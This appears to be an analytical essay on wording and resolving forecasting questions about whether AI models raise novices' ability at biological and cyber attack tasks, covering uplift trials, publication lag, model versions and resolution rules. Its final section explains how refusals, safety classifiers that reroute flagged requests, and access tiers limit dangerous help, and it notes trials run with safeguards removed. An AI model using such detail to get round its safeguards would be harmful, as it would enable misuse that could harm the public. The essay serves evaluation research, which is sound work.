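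One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. If the comparison group improves gradually along with the models, each new study can find modest uplift while people's absolute ability rises a great deal. Better free models that anyone can download add to this drift. A question that covers each group's success rate as well as the ratio would at least make the drift visible.

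### Why positive and null results age differently

A positive result can serve as a minimum for newer models when the four premises hold. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. It would be surprising if a much stronger and equally cooperative model provided only a trivial benefit on the same tasks, with AI still blocked in the control group. The result is much weaker evidence about tasks in a physical laboratory.

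A null result carries forward to a newer model only if that model is no more capable, no more willing to help and no easier to use, and the control group performs no worse. Newer models are usually more capable, so "no uplift was found in 2025" is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. Active Site's null result was imprecise even for the models of its time.

RAND's null result on attack plans came from 2023 models. In its 2025 article, Anthropic reported that in trials of a similar design, participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than an internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic attributed the contrast with RAND's result to better models. That is plausible, but Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the version of Claude it supplied, so the comparison does not isolate capability.

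A null result can also reflect the task. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with the internet alone. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well. That left little room for improvement, so repeating the pilot with a newer model would probably produce another null result.

### Connecting old results to new models

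Benchmarks are the quickest way to compare an old model with a new one because they need no participants. However, Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models all score too highly to be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking many benchmarks, which gives comparable scores to models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

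Translating a benchmark score into uplift is harder. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Novices in Active Site's trial that summer had access to the leading models of the time, and only 5.2% completed the core tasks. Nobody could have predicted that figure from the benchmark. Similarly, a higher score can show that a new model knows more, but not how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory. Too few trials exist to estimate the relationship between scores and uplift.

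Developers' own trials provide more direct evidence, and developers usually publish the results with the model, which avoids most of the delay. Anthropic has run a planning trial on several generations of Claude. Participants have up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group has only basic internet resources. Biodefence experts grade the plans with a detailed rubric and count the critical failures. Because the task and the grading stay similar, a rise in scores between generations is reasonable evidence that newer models help more with this kind of planning. But the groups can be very small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

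Anthropic later tested biologists with PhD-level training. Those using Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 people for Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. No plan in that trial was fully viable.

The second pair of scores gives a ratio of about 1.7, which is lower than 1.97, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview helped less than Opus 4.5. The tasks and the participants may have differed, and a stronger control group would lower the ratio by itself. The maximum score also limits the ratio. With a perfect score of 1 and a control group average of 0.37, the ratio can't exceed 2.7, and if the control group averaged 0.55, no model could double its score. The two results therefore don't measure change between models, and neither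 is comparable with the earlier planning trials, which were designed around people without expert training. Resolving a question about whether uplift "increased since the last model" would require the same task, the same kind of participants and the same scoring in both trials.

A stronger design would randomly assign participants to the old model, the new model or neither. Everyone would work in the same months, with the same general familiarity with AI, and both models would be compared with the same control group. This is difficult once the older model has been retired. Active Site could repeat its trial with 2026 models, but it could not include Claude Opus 4 for comparison unless Anthropic restored access. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that developers guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study and let researchers use older versions in secure environments.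 Without such an arrangement, only the developer can run this test after retiring the older model.

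## Deadlines that pass before the evidence arrives

In the invented timeline, researchers found a doubling with Model A before the deadline, but the question resolved NO because their paper came out a month after it. Analysis, writing and a security review may have taken up the rest of the year. The later paper doesn't change the resolution, even though nobody made a mistake at any step.

That NO looks the same as one based on a null result, but it is mostly evidence about the pace of research rather than about AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of Active Site's trial, most slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A deadline that passed without results would have given them much less reason to do so.

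### Three readings of a deadline

Suppose a forecasting question is whether AI will at least double novices' success at a laboratory task "by 31 December 2026". The date could apply to the capability, the test or the published result. In the invented timeline, the answer depends on which of these is meant.

| Reading | What must happen by the deadline | Answer in the invented timeline | When a NO becomes certain |
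|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | A developer releases a model that would double success | YES (Model A, 1 February 2026) | Possibly never, because a later study could still test a model from before the deadline |
| The test is done | Researchers finish collecting data that show a doubling | YES (31 May 2026) | When every team that finished by the deadline has published or given up |
| The result is public | A study that shows a doubling comes out | NO (published 1 February 2027) | At the deadline |

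Most people who ask about uplift want to know about a model's capability, but evidence about it comes late, and publication is only one reason. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts on AI and biology repeatedly described the lag between developing frontier models and testing them as a bottleneck. A model may therefore have a capability for months before anybody starts to measure it.

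Some questions set a deadline for the model's release rather than for the evidence. One example is *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* on Manifold, a play-money prediction site where users write the questions. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or that show early signs of autonomy. The question resolved YES on 23 May, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. The answer came quickly because developers classify their own models at release. But a classification is a company's judgement about risk, and it doesn't measure how much better people perform with the model. A NO would also have been harder to reach, because on 1 January 2026 somebody would have had to decide how long to wait for new evidence about models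 from 2025.

Reading the deadline as the date of the test creates a different problem, because outsiders may not know that a test has happened. In the comments on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026, one user pointed out that a developer's internal tests might justify YES while the public heard only a vague statement about a worrying capability. The reply was that a vague statement would not be enough, but an announcement of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge probably would. The question could therefore resolve differently for two developers with identical test results if they worded their announcements differently.

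Publication is the only one of the three events that an administrator can reliably check on the day of the deadline, which is a good reason to use it in resolution criteria. But the answer then depends on how quickly researchers publish.

### The chance of YES when results come late

A simple model with invented numbers shows the size of this effect. Suppose that uplift studies come out at random times, at an average rate of two a year, and that each has a 0.3 chance of meeting a question's criteria. The question is open for 12 months, so the expected number of qualifying studies is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the studies are independent of one another, the chance that none qualifies is exp(−0.6), or about 55%. The chance of YES is therefore

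1 − exp(−0.6) ≈ 45%.

The result is lower than 60% because two studies may qualify in the same year, and the question can resolve only once.

This calculation treats all 12 months as useful. Now suppose that a study counts only if developers released the tested model after the question opened, and that eight months pass between a model's release and the publication of a result. Eight months is realistic, since the models that Active Site's participants had from the first day were at least about that old when the paper appeared. No qualifying result can come out in the first eight months, so only the last four count. The expected number of qualifying studies falls to 2 × 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the chance of YES to

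1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

The question's author could avoid this by letting older models count. Results could then arrive throughout the year, but they would describe weaker models, so each would be less likely to show a doubling. If each study has a 0.15 chance of showing one, the expected number of qualifying studies is 0.3 and the chance of YES is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%.

| Rule | Studies expected to count | Chance that each meets the criteria | Chance of YES | Chance that no study counts |
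|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models only, no lag | 2 | 0.3 | 45% | 14% |
| New models only, eight-month lag | 0.67 | 0.3 | 18% | 51% |
| Older models count | 2 | 0.15 | 26% | 14% |

The 26% holds only if every study in the year tests an older model. If the studies in the last four months tested new models at 0.3 each, the chance of YES would be 33%, still well below 45%. An author who faces a lag therefore has to accept either a shorter effective window or older models, and both make YES less likely.

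With the same eight-month lag, a two-year question loses a third of its period, while a one-year question loses two thirds. The lag lowers the two-year question's chance of resolving YES from 70% to 55%. A question about new models that lasts eight months or less can only resolve NO, however much those models help people. Extending the deadline for publication, but not for testing, would restore the lost months.

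Real studies appear less regularly than in the model. There are so few that a forecaster who knows of a trial under way should use its dates instead of an average rate. A question that counts developers' own trials is closer to the first row of the table, because those results tend to be published when the AI model is released. However, a question writer might exclude these trials because their groups are often very small.

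### What a forecast of 18% measures

In the model, the forecaster thinks each new study has a 30% chance of finding a doubling. The forecast is lower, at 18%, mainly because there may be no study to count, so someone who took it to mean that forecasters doubt AI provides much uplift would be wrong. Of the 82% chance of NO, 51 percentage points come from cases in which no study counts and 31 from cases in which at least one counts but none meets the criteria.

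Even a forecaster certain that every new study would find a doubling could not go above 49%, the chance that at least one study counts. A forecaster who gave each study only a 0.1 chance of finding one, and who expected no lag, would also reach 18%, since 2 × 0.1 is again 0.2. The two forecasters at 18% disagree strongly about AI, since their chances for each study differ by a factor of three, but the platform would record the same number for both.

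A NO is also weak evidence about whether the new models help much. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that each study has a 0.5 chance of resolving the question YES, because the new models help a lot, or a 0.1 chance, because they don't. With the eight-month lag, learning that the question resolved NO lowers the probability that the chance is 0.5 from 50% to 43%. If the reader also learns that no study came out, the probability returns to 50%, assuming the delay had nothing to do with the result. If instead one study came out and fell short, the probability drops to 36%. An administrator who recorded the reason for a NO would therefore give readers most of the useful information.

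More careful wording can widen the gap between what people want to know and what a forecast measures. A comment on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* makes the general point that the more an author specifies the criteria, the more likely they are to diverge from the short headline that most people read. For example, the headline "Will AI double novices' success in the laboratory?" is about a capability, but once the author adds a randomized design, a new model and a publication deadline, the forecast is largely about the schedules of a few research teams.

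Polymarket, a large prediction market, explains in *How are markets clarified* that a market's title describes it but the written rules determine how it resolves. This is fair to traders, who can read the rules before they bet, but it does not help a journalist or an official who quotes the title and the percentage.

### The Manifold question on pandemic agents

Manifold's question *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* had this problem and a partial solution to it. It asked about access to pandemic agents, meaning pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Its author worked at SecureBio, though not on evaluating the models, and disclosed this.

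The starting point was a pair of studies from early 2024, RAND's null result on attack plans and a study by OpenAI. OpenAI had found no statistically significant effect either, but it interpreted its results as a sign that a research version of GPT-4 might help experts to find information about biological threats. The author provided for three outcomes:

- YES if a similar report found that participants with a model had "far easier access" to pandemic agents than participants without one.
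- NO if a similar report found little change from the conclusions of the two earlier studies.
- N/A, Manifold's term for cancelling a market, if no similar report appeared.

"Access" meant a theoretical plan that experts in biology or virology judged workable, so nobody had to obtain a pathogen. If the resolution was ambiguous, the author would consult two named people and follow the majority view.

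The N/A rule is the best part of the design, because it separates the absence of evidence from evidence of no uplift, which a default NO would have combined. But a report that found a model made planning moderately easier would fit neither YES nor NO, since that is more than "little change" and less than "far easier". The baseline is also slightly unclear, because OpenAI expressed more concern in its conclusion than RAND did.

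The deadline is also unclear. The headline suggests that the capability must exist by the end of June 2025. The criteria require a report but don't specify whether it must be public by then, or whether an August report on a May model would count.

Active Site's trial began four days before the deadline. It measured laboratory work rather than plans, so it would probably not have counted as a similar report at any date. But a planning study that started on the same day would also have missed the deadline. Anthropic's planning trials with its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, were a closer match to RAND's study. Before counting them, someone would have had to decide whether much higher scores meant "far easier access" even if few of the plans were workable.

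Traders began to disagree about the criteria before the deadline. In April 2025, when ten people had traded and YES stood at 63%, a commenter argued that OpenAI's o1 models might already have met them. In OpenAI's own evaluation, experts compared the models' answers to long questions about biological risk with answers from other experts, and preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time. OpenAI had also raised its risk rating from low to medium because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

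The argument has two weaknesses. The evaluation compared a model with experts, whereas the earlier studies compared people who had a model with people who did not. A model can write better answers than an expert without making the expert any better, so the evaluation did not measure uplift. The comment also treated a statistically significant advantage as enough for YES, but such an advantage can be small, and the author had asked for far easier access. Still, the word "similar" was vague enough for the argument to be reasonable.

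Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists the question as resolved, with 13 traders and a figure of 47%, but doesn't show whether it resolved YES, NO or N/A. The figure is most likely the last market price, because the site shows figures such as 1% and 10% for the author's other resolved markets. If so, traders were almost evenly divided when trading stopped. A price set by so few traders means little, but an even split at the end of a market is what one would expect if people disagreed about what counted as well as about what would happen.

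### A threshold that models crossed too early

Forecasts can also fail when the evidence arrives years before anyone expects it. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presented forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The institute asked them to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how it would change if AI models reached various capabilities.

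In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent did not expect AI to do this until after 2030.

OpenAI's o3 had reached this capability by April 2025. The institute had finished its survey by then, and says models reached some of the capabilities in the months after it. The institute itself established o3's result, with SecureBio, by comparing the model's score with those of human teams. The forecast was therefore wrong by more than five years, and it was already outdated about three months before it was published.

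The evidence arrived quickly because a benchmark needs no new participants for each model. The virology test has 322 questions covering practical laboratory knowledge, theory and images, eWeek reported in April 2025. The survey also contained scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. A trial of that capability, even with a harmless substitute, would take months. If models had crossed the virology test threshold and the synthesis threshold on the same day, forecasters would have learned about the virology test first, perhaps by a year or more.

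If a platform had opened a question in July 2025 on when AI would match the virologists, the event would already have happened. Metaculus describes a similar case, a question on whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026. Facebook had already introduced the feature when the question opened, but the question's author didn't know. Administrators resolved the question as ambiguous. An uplift question can fail the same way if a developer has unpublished results when the question opens.

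The wording could have caused a dispute even if the result had been clear. In its text, the institute describes o3 as matching the virologists, but the chart shows forecasts of when AI will outperform the best team. If o3 had tied with that team, a strict administrator could have resolved a question about matching as YES and one about outperforming as NO.

### How platforms treat late evidence

Platforms distinguish late events from late evidence. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date the criteria were met, even if conclusive evidence comes later. If a question asked when researchers would first complete a trial that showed a doubling, the answer could be May 2026 even if the paper establishing it came out in February 2027. If the question asked when such a paper would appear, the answer would be February 2027.

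Metaculus requires some questions with a fixed end to be resolved on the resolution date from the best information available. It can change a resolution afterwards, but mainly when the original answer was wrong given what people could have known at the time. A study published a month after the deadline does not make the earlier NO wrong in this sense. A question writer who wants late results to count has to say so in the criteria. Some election questions, for example, provide for a first resolution on early results and a second on the final count.

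The choice between NO and "Ambiguous" also depends on what the question's author meant the deadline to apply to. Metaculus may resolve a question as ambiguous when the available material lacks the information needed to resolve it. If the question is whether a study was public by 31 December, it resolves NO when a search finds none. "Ambiguous" is easier to defend when the question is whether a capability existed by then, because a search that finds nothing leaves the truth unknown. If the author mixes the two readings, people can argue for either resolution.

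Manifold leaves most of these decisions to the person who wrote the question. As of April 2026, it advised creators to consider extending the closing date if they did not expect a resolution soon. Extending the date keeps the market open while a study is in progress, but a paper that misses a publication deadline in the question's text still misses it. Only moderators and staff could cancel a market by resolving it N/A, and Manifold told creators not to count on that option. The pandemic-agents question used N/A for one of its three outcomes, so a creator who copied its design under the 2026 rules would need a moderator's help if no report appeared.

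Manifold's guidance also lets moderators reopen other people's markets that close while the outcome is unclear. If something has happened that may satisfy the criteria, moderators first try to get the creator to decide, and may wait a couple of months when the alternative is cancellation. After that, three moderators must agree on an answer, or they cancel the market. Polymarket can add context to a market's rules after trading has begun, when unforeseen events occur. Publication lag is foreseeable, so question writers should not rely on a late clarification to deal with it. A clarification that admitted late results could also change the answer for people who had bet on the original text.

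### Default NO against annulment

A default NO has clear advantages. Every question gets an answer, forecasters know the rule in advance, and nobody has to judge whether the evidence justified an answer. People who understand the lag can include it in their forecasts, and the scoring penalizes anyone who ignores it. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. When a question resolves NO, a forecast of 45% scores 0.20 and a forecast of 18% scores 0.03. The second forecaster can score better by knowing more about research schedules, even if both have the same view of AI.

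Annulling a question when no study counts removes the effect of the research schedule from the score. For the question with the eight-month lag, the chance that at least one study counts is 49% and the chance of YES is 18%, so the chance of YES among scored cases is 18/49, or about 37%. That is much closer to the forecaster's view of an individual study (30%). However, 51% of such questions would end without a score.

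*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user's essay on Manifold, lists several objections to annulment. Annulment wastes people's work and gives those who expect it less reason to forecast accurately. On Manifold, it also cancels the profits of traders who bought and sold before the end. The essay accepts annulment when the criteria provide for it in advance, which would cover an uplift question with an explicit rule about missing studies.

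Its most serious objection is that annulment is fair only if it is about equally likely whatever the true answer is, which may not hold for uplift studies. Suppose ten teams finish studies and three find a doubling. If all ten publish, 30% of the results are positive. If a security review blocks one of the positive studies, the share falls to two in nine, or 22%. If three of the teams with null results never write them up, it rises to three in seven, or 43%. Forecasts that count only when a study appears would reflect these distortions. A default NO is also biased, because blocking a positive study pushes the answer towards NO, while abandoning a null study leaves it unchanged.

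If a question resolves YES when a study shows a doubling and is annulled in every other case, it can never resolve NO. Forecasters would then do best to answer close to 100%, whatever they believed, because only a YES would count towards their scores. Metaculus warns against questions of this kind. The question should be annulled only if no study of the required type appears, and should resolve NO if such a study finds no doubling.

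Even then, people have a reason to argue about which studies qualify. A trader who bet on YES would gain by claiming that a study with a null result was too different to count, because cancellation would return the stake. The word "similar" in the pandemic-agents question leaves room for this argument. A list of requirements, such as random assignment and a control group with internet access, would leave much less room for it.

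Default NO is better when the publication itself matters, for instance to an official who needs to know whether a trial's results will be out before a January decision. If the aim is to learn what forecasters think about AI, annulment is better, provided the question writer defines in advance what triggers it and accepts that many questions will end without a score.

An author can also obtain both forecasts with what Metaculus calls a conditional pair. The first question is whether a qualifying study will appear by the deadline. The second is whether such a study will show a doubling, and it resolves NO if none appears. Forecasters predict the second answer twice, once assuming that a study appears and once assuming that none does, and Metaculus annuls the prediction whose assumption turns out to be false. In the invented example, they would give a 49% chance that a study appears and a 37%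 chance of a doubling if it does. The product is the original 18%, but a reader can now see how much the lag lowers it.

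## Which model or version a result applies to

Even when a study comes out before the deadline, the administrator has to decide whether the researchers tested the model the question is about. The administrator often can't tell from the model's name, because people use the same name for several things, and developers can change most of them without changing the name.

### What a model name can refer to

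| Level | Example | What can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Anthropic's Claude models | The developer adds new releases and retires old ones |
| Release | GPT-5 | The developer updates the model behind the name |
| Snapshot | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06), a build from 6 May 2025 | Nothing in the model, though the tools and settings around it can change |
| Product | ChatGPT | The developer replaces the model or offers several |
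| Surrounding system | A model with web search and a high reasoning effort | The tools, the hidden instructions, the effort setting and even which model answers |

A snapshot is the most precise of these, but researchers rarely name one. Only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit gave a dated build or an equally exact identifier.

Even a snapshot doesn't specify the settings and usage limits that applied when the model was tested. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which Iacono cites, covered more than 18,000 records and found that few reported this setting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants with AI could use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes long reports, but only once an hour. Someone with unlimited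 access to the same model might have done better.

Even careful researchers sometimes can't find out exactly which model they used, because the developer doesn't reveal it. Iacono's paper identifies the AI model that helped produce it as GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the label ChatGPT displayed. ChatGPT did not show which build was answering or how it was routing requests.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

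In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute reported that another checkpoint, also named Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the same attack in 6 of 10. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model from one point in its development.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete this attack in at least half of its runs. The April result points to NO and the May result to YES, and an administrator could not tell from the question which checkpoint to use. Waiting for more evidence would not help, because each result could be correct for its own checkpoint.

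The difference could also be luck. If both checkpoints were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap of three or more would still occur about 37% of the time. An author who sets a threshold for so few runs should therefore expect repeat tests of the same checkpoint to land on both sides of it.

Neither result measures human uplift, because the institute tested the model alone. But an uplift trial of Mythos Preview would have the same problem with the name, so the researchers would need to report which checkpoint their participants used.

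### Requests that another model answers

According to Iacono, Anthropic reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could be routed to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A user who had chosen Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from Opus 4.8.

Switching between models matters more for uplift studies than for most research, because requests about dangerous biology or hacking are the most likely to trigger safeguards. A trial "of Fable 5" on such a subject could partly test Opus 4.8, and the switch would happen at the steps researchers most wanted to measure. If participants worked only on harmless substitutes, fewer requests might be switched, and the result would describe Fable 5 more accurately but be a poorer guide to real misuse.

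*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the effect of assigning people access to an AI system from the effect on the people who actually use it. Answers from Opus 4.8 are part of what a customer gets from access to Fable 5, so they count toward a result about access but not toward a claim about what Fable 5 itself can do. A question's author should specify which one they mean, because "uplift from Fable 5" could mean either.

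### Trials in which people use several models

In two of the main biology trials, participants moved freely between models from different developers. Hong and colleagues defined the permitted models by family. Their protocol allowed ChatGPT models "inclusive but not limited to" o3, with similar wording for Claude and Gemini, so participants could also use new releases in those families during the trial. The trial blocked other AI tools, including Grok and GitHub Copilot.

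The researchers also counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that each model family generated. OpenAI's models produced 41.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 models 32.6% and Anthropic's Claude models 25.7%. These shares don't show how much each family contributed to any uplift, because a wordy model generates more tokens for the same amount of help, and one correct answer can matter more than a long conversation. Within the AI group, heavier use did not significantly predict success at growing cells.

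Comparing people who preferred Claude with people who preferred Gemini would not solve the problem either. The researchers assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose their own models. If more diligent participants favored one developer, its models would look better than they were.

People also combine models. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The researchers regard the use of several models as a strength, because someone planning an attack could check one model against another or switch models after a refusal. Their main result, an odds ratio of 4.16, therefore applies to the whole collection of models, and the ratio for o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone is unknown.

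To separate the effects of each developer's models, researchers would have to randomly assign each participant to a single developer. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group. Three AI groups and one control group of that size would need about 300 people, almost twice as many as they enrolled. Even then, the trial would be better at comparing each developer with the control group than at detecting differences between developers, which are probably smaller.

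Mixed trials are well suited to questions about what the AI tools of a given period do for people, but they can't resolve a question about one named model unless the question's author accepts a result that other models contributed to.

### Changes during a study

Paskov and colleagues use the term "intervention fidelity" for whether participants receive the treatment that the researchers specified. Of the nine challenges they describe for uplift studies, they rate only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier trials. An AI developer may update a model, its hidden instructions, its filters or its tools at any time, often without telling the researchers, whereas a drug's formulation doesn't normally change during a trial.

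One cybersecurity team designed its experiment around models that could run code and install software tools, but its model became less cooperative before the study began. By the time the team noticed the change, it no longer had access to the earlier snapshot and could not switch back.

If a model update reaches only some members of the AI group, people who are supposed to receive the same treatment no longer do. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a threat to the trial's internal validity, meaning its ability to attribute a difference in results to the treatment. If everyone in the group gets the update on the same day, the comparison with the control group can remain sound, but the result then describes a system that changed during the trial rather than one fixed model.

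The earlier example of 100 novices shows what this can do to a resolution. Suppose that half of each group finishes before an update and half afterwards:

| Period | Success with AI | Success without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 1.6 |
| After the update | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 2.4 |
| Whole trial | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.0 |

The ratio for the whole trial is 2, but neither version produced that ratio on its own. A question about the original version would resolve NO based on the first row, and one about the updated version would resolve YES based on the second. With only 25 people per group in each period, the difference between the rows could easily be due to chance, so an administrator should be reluctant to split a trial this way unless the criteria require it.

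Longer studies are more likely to overlap with a model update. A task that takes an afternoon rarely will, but Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks. An update can also affect the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a major mid-study release that tempts control participants to break the rules by using public AI tools.

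Under the guidelines, researchers should report the model's name and version, its settings, the exact prompts and the interface design. The guidelines also recommend "pinning" the version, which means requesting one fixed build throughout, and checking whether any change to the AI system during the study affects the conclusions. Outsiders can't inspect most commercial models, so the guidelines stress keeping logs of what participants asked and what the system returned.

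A paper that followed this advice would give an administrator most of what they need. But the guidelines date from 2026, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. They are also voluntary, so question writers can't assume that the next trial will meet them. Pinning also has a drawback, because participants in a long trial would be using a fixed build while the public moved on to newer ones.

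### Common wordings and hard cases

Researchers use the term "frontier model" broadly. Hong and colleagues wrote that their participants had access to all frontier models from three developers, and their list included o4-mini, a smaller model, and several models from the GPT-4 series. Iacono applies the term to recently released, highly capable general-purpose models, whether or not they are the best at every task. An administrator who accepts a paper's label will therefore count many more models than one who consults a ranking. The question's author can prevent this discrepancy by naming an index and a cut-off, such as the ten highest-scoring models on the first day of data collection.

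"State of the art" is narrower because it suggests the best model, but the author still has to specify the task, since the leading model for mathematics may not be the leader for virology. The term can also be ambiguous when a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access later that month and restored it on 1 July. If Fable 5 was the strongest model for a given task, it is unclear whether the state of the art during the suspension was still Fable 5 or the best model that people could still use.

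"Publicly available" sounds factual, but it has at least three hard cases:

- **Restricted release.** Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A trial with approved testers could show large uplift from a model that the public could not use, and it would not count.
- **Temporary suspension.** Fable 5 was unavailable on 30 June 2026 and available a day later. A question that checks availability on one date could exclude it because of a single day, while one that asks about availability "in 2026" would include it.
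- **Partial retirement.** In October 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from its app but not from its programming interface, which lets software send requests to a model. Developers could still use GPT-5.5, but most members of the public would have found that it had gone.

Each case has a reasonable answer, but the question's author has to choose it in advance. Counting the programming interface makes sense for a question about misuse, since a determined person could learn to use it, but the app may be the better test for a question about ordinary novices.

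The word "released" can be just as vague. Iacono notes that when the developer Kimi announced its K3 model on 16 July 2026, it had not yet published the full weights, the files that let others run the model themselves. A forecaster could date the release from the announcement or from the publication of the weights.

The phrase "GPT-5 or a successor" works well for the main line of models, such as GPT-5.1. It is less clear for GPT-5.3 Codex, which specialises in programming, or for a smaller and cheaper model released later, because a model can come after GPT-5 without replacing it. The phrase also doesn't require a successor to be better, so a question writer who wants a stronger model needs to add a minimum score to the criteria.

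The wording "any language model" avoids most of these arguments, but it lets a result for a 2023 model resolve a question that readers take to be about current AI. It is also unclear which systems the wording covers. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a system for biology research with specialised training on genomic and protocol data, and an administrator would have to decide whether such a system counts. Language models also write the AI answers in search results. If the control group could see those answers, both groups had access to a language model, and a strict reader could argue that the trial did not make the required comparison.

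### One result under four wordings

Suppose researchers test 100 novices in April and May 2026 and publish the results on 1 December, before the hypothetical question's deadline. The 50 people in the AI group can use Model A and Model R, a rival of similar strength. Their success rate is twice the control group's, as in the earlier example.

Both models were among the most capable when the trial took place. By December, several much stronger models have come out. Model A's developer has removed it from the app but kept it in the programming interface, while Model R is still in its own developer's app. Four versions of the question differ only in how they describe the AI:

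| "Access to ... at least doubles novices' success" | Resolution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a frontier AI model | Disputed | YES if the date of testing matters, NO if the date of publication does |
| any language model | YES | Both models qualify |
| an AI model that is publicly available when the study comes out | Disputed | YES if the programming interface counts. If only an app counts, Model A fails, and nobody knows how much of the doubling came from Model R |
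| Model A | NO | No group had Model A alone, so the trial does not show what Model A did |

The last resolution is the most likely to annoy forecasters, since someone who predicted YES could point out that everyone in the AI group had access to Model A. But the question is about the difference Model A makes, and Model R could have provided most of the help. With no other study by the deadline, the question resolves to NO by default.

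Adding "when data collection began" after "frontier AI model" would settle one dispute as YES, and stating that availability through a programming interface counts would settle the other as YES. The fourth version would also resolve YES if it read "Model A, alone or with other models", but the forecast would no longer be about Model A in particular.

### Details that a question should ask for

Iacono proposes that researchers publish a list of "Model Facts", which includes the exact model, the provider, the way users reached it, the region, the dates, the reasoning effort and the tools. A question's author can adapt this list for the resolution criteria:

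- The developer and the model, with the snapshot if the question depends on one build. If any version sold under the name will do, the criteria should say that instead.
- The route by which participants used the model, such as an app, a programming interface or another company's cloud service.
- The tools and settings that could change the result, especially web search, the ability to run code and reasoning effort.
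- Whether other models could answer requests through routing, and whether the study still counts if they did.
- Whether participants could use other models. If they could, the author can set a minimum share for the named model, but should specify the unit, since shares of tokens, requests and working time may differ.
- What happens if the model changes during the study. One option is to count the whole trial if the change reached everyone in the AI group at once.
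- The date on which words such as "frontier" or "available" apply, and the source that decides.
- The safeguards in place, which are part of what makes one version different from another.

Making every item compulsory would be a mistake, because a question that no published study can satisfy will resolve NO however well the models perform. Most papers in Iacono's audit would have failed the first item if it required a snapshot. It is more practical to require only the few facts on which the answer depends and let the administrator ask the researchers for the rest.

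For a question about Model A, the criteria could read: "The AI group must have had access to Model A, through any route, and to no other AI model that participants could select. Updates under the same name and automatic routing do not disqualify a study. The paper or its authors must confirm the dates of testing and the tools available." Under these criteria, the invented trial clearly would not count, because its participants could select Model R. Forecasters would know before making a prediction that such a trial would be excluded.

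## When the tested version has different safeguards from the deployed one

The draft criteria for Model A accept access "through any route". A trial of a specially supplied version that answers every question would therefore count the same as a trial of the version customers use. On a subject such as virology, the two versions can give people very different amounts of help.

### Refusals, classifiers and access tiers

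Developers limit dangerous help by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and intervene when the subject looks dangerous. They can also divide users into access tiers, so that the public gets the strictest version while vetted customers, such as security specialists, get one that answers more requests.

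A classifier can block a flagged request or, as with Claude Fable 5, pass it to a weaker model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's users see a message when this happens. Classifiers also flag some harmless questions, so they can affect an uplift study even if its participants never ask about anything dangerous.

"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer switched off the classifiers but left the trained refusals in place, or that it supplied a version that answers dangerous questions directly. Trials with this label may therefore have tested quite different versions.

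### Two questions in one sentence

"Does Model A double novices' success?" can be a question about the model's capability, meaning how much its knowledge can add to what a person can do, or about the product, meaning how much it adds for someone who encounters its safeguards.

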